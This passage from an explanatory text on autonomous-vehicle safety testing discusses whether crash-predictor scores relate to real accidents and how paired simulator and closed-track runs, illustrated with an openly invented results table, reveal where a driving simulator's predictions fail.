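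Field data can also show whether a safety criterion is related to accidents. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission presented such a test in October 2026, based on recordings of real driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.88, and time to collision with an AUC of 0.83. A robustness score would have to add information to these simple measures, and only recordings of this kind could show whether it does.

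### Testing the simulator against the road

The fourth premise, that results in the simulator hold on the road, is credible only for conditions in which someone has compared simulator results with road results. Without such a comparison, a robustness result from highway-env or CARLA is evidence only about the simulated car.

Paired tests would provide the comparison. The tester runs the same policy through matching scenes in the simulator and on a closed track, with and without the same perturbation, and repeats each run several times. Suppose 100 perturbed scenes give these invented results:

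| | Fails on the track | Passes on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in the simulator | 12 | 8 |
| Passes in the simulator | 6 | 74 |

The simulator's result matches the track's in 86 scenes, only four more than if it had predicted a pass every time. It is more useful to know that the simulator catches 12 of the 18 failures on the track, and that 6 of its 80 passes (7.5%) are wrong. For certification, those six wrong passes are the dangerous errors, while the eight false failures mainly waste engineering time.

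The pairs can also show which part of the simulator is wrong. If the six missed failures appear in the simulator once the tester enters the car's measured braking delay, its model of the vehicle's dynamics was wrong. The tester then has to confirm the correction on new scenes, because almost any simulator will match the results used to adjust it.

How closely simulated results must match real ones depends on their purpose. For choosing between two policies, a correct ranking may be enough, and the simulator roughly achieved that for the racing cars once the lidar faults were included. Claiming a particular collision rate requires the simulated rate to match the real one. A track test can't safely reproduce a crash at motorway speed with people in the other cars, so testers will still have to extrapolate from milder accidents to the most serious ones.
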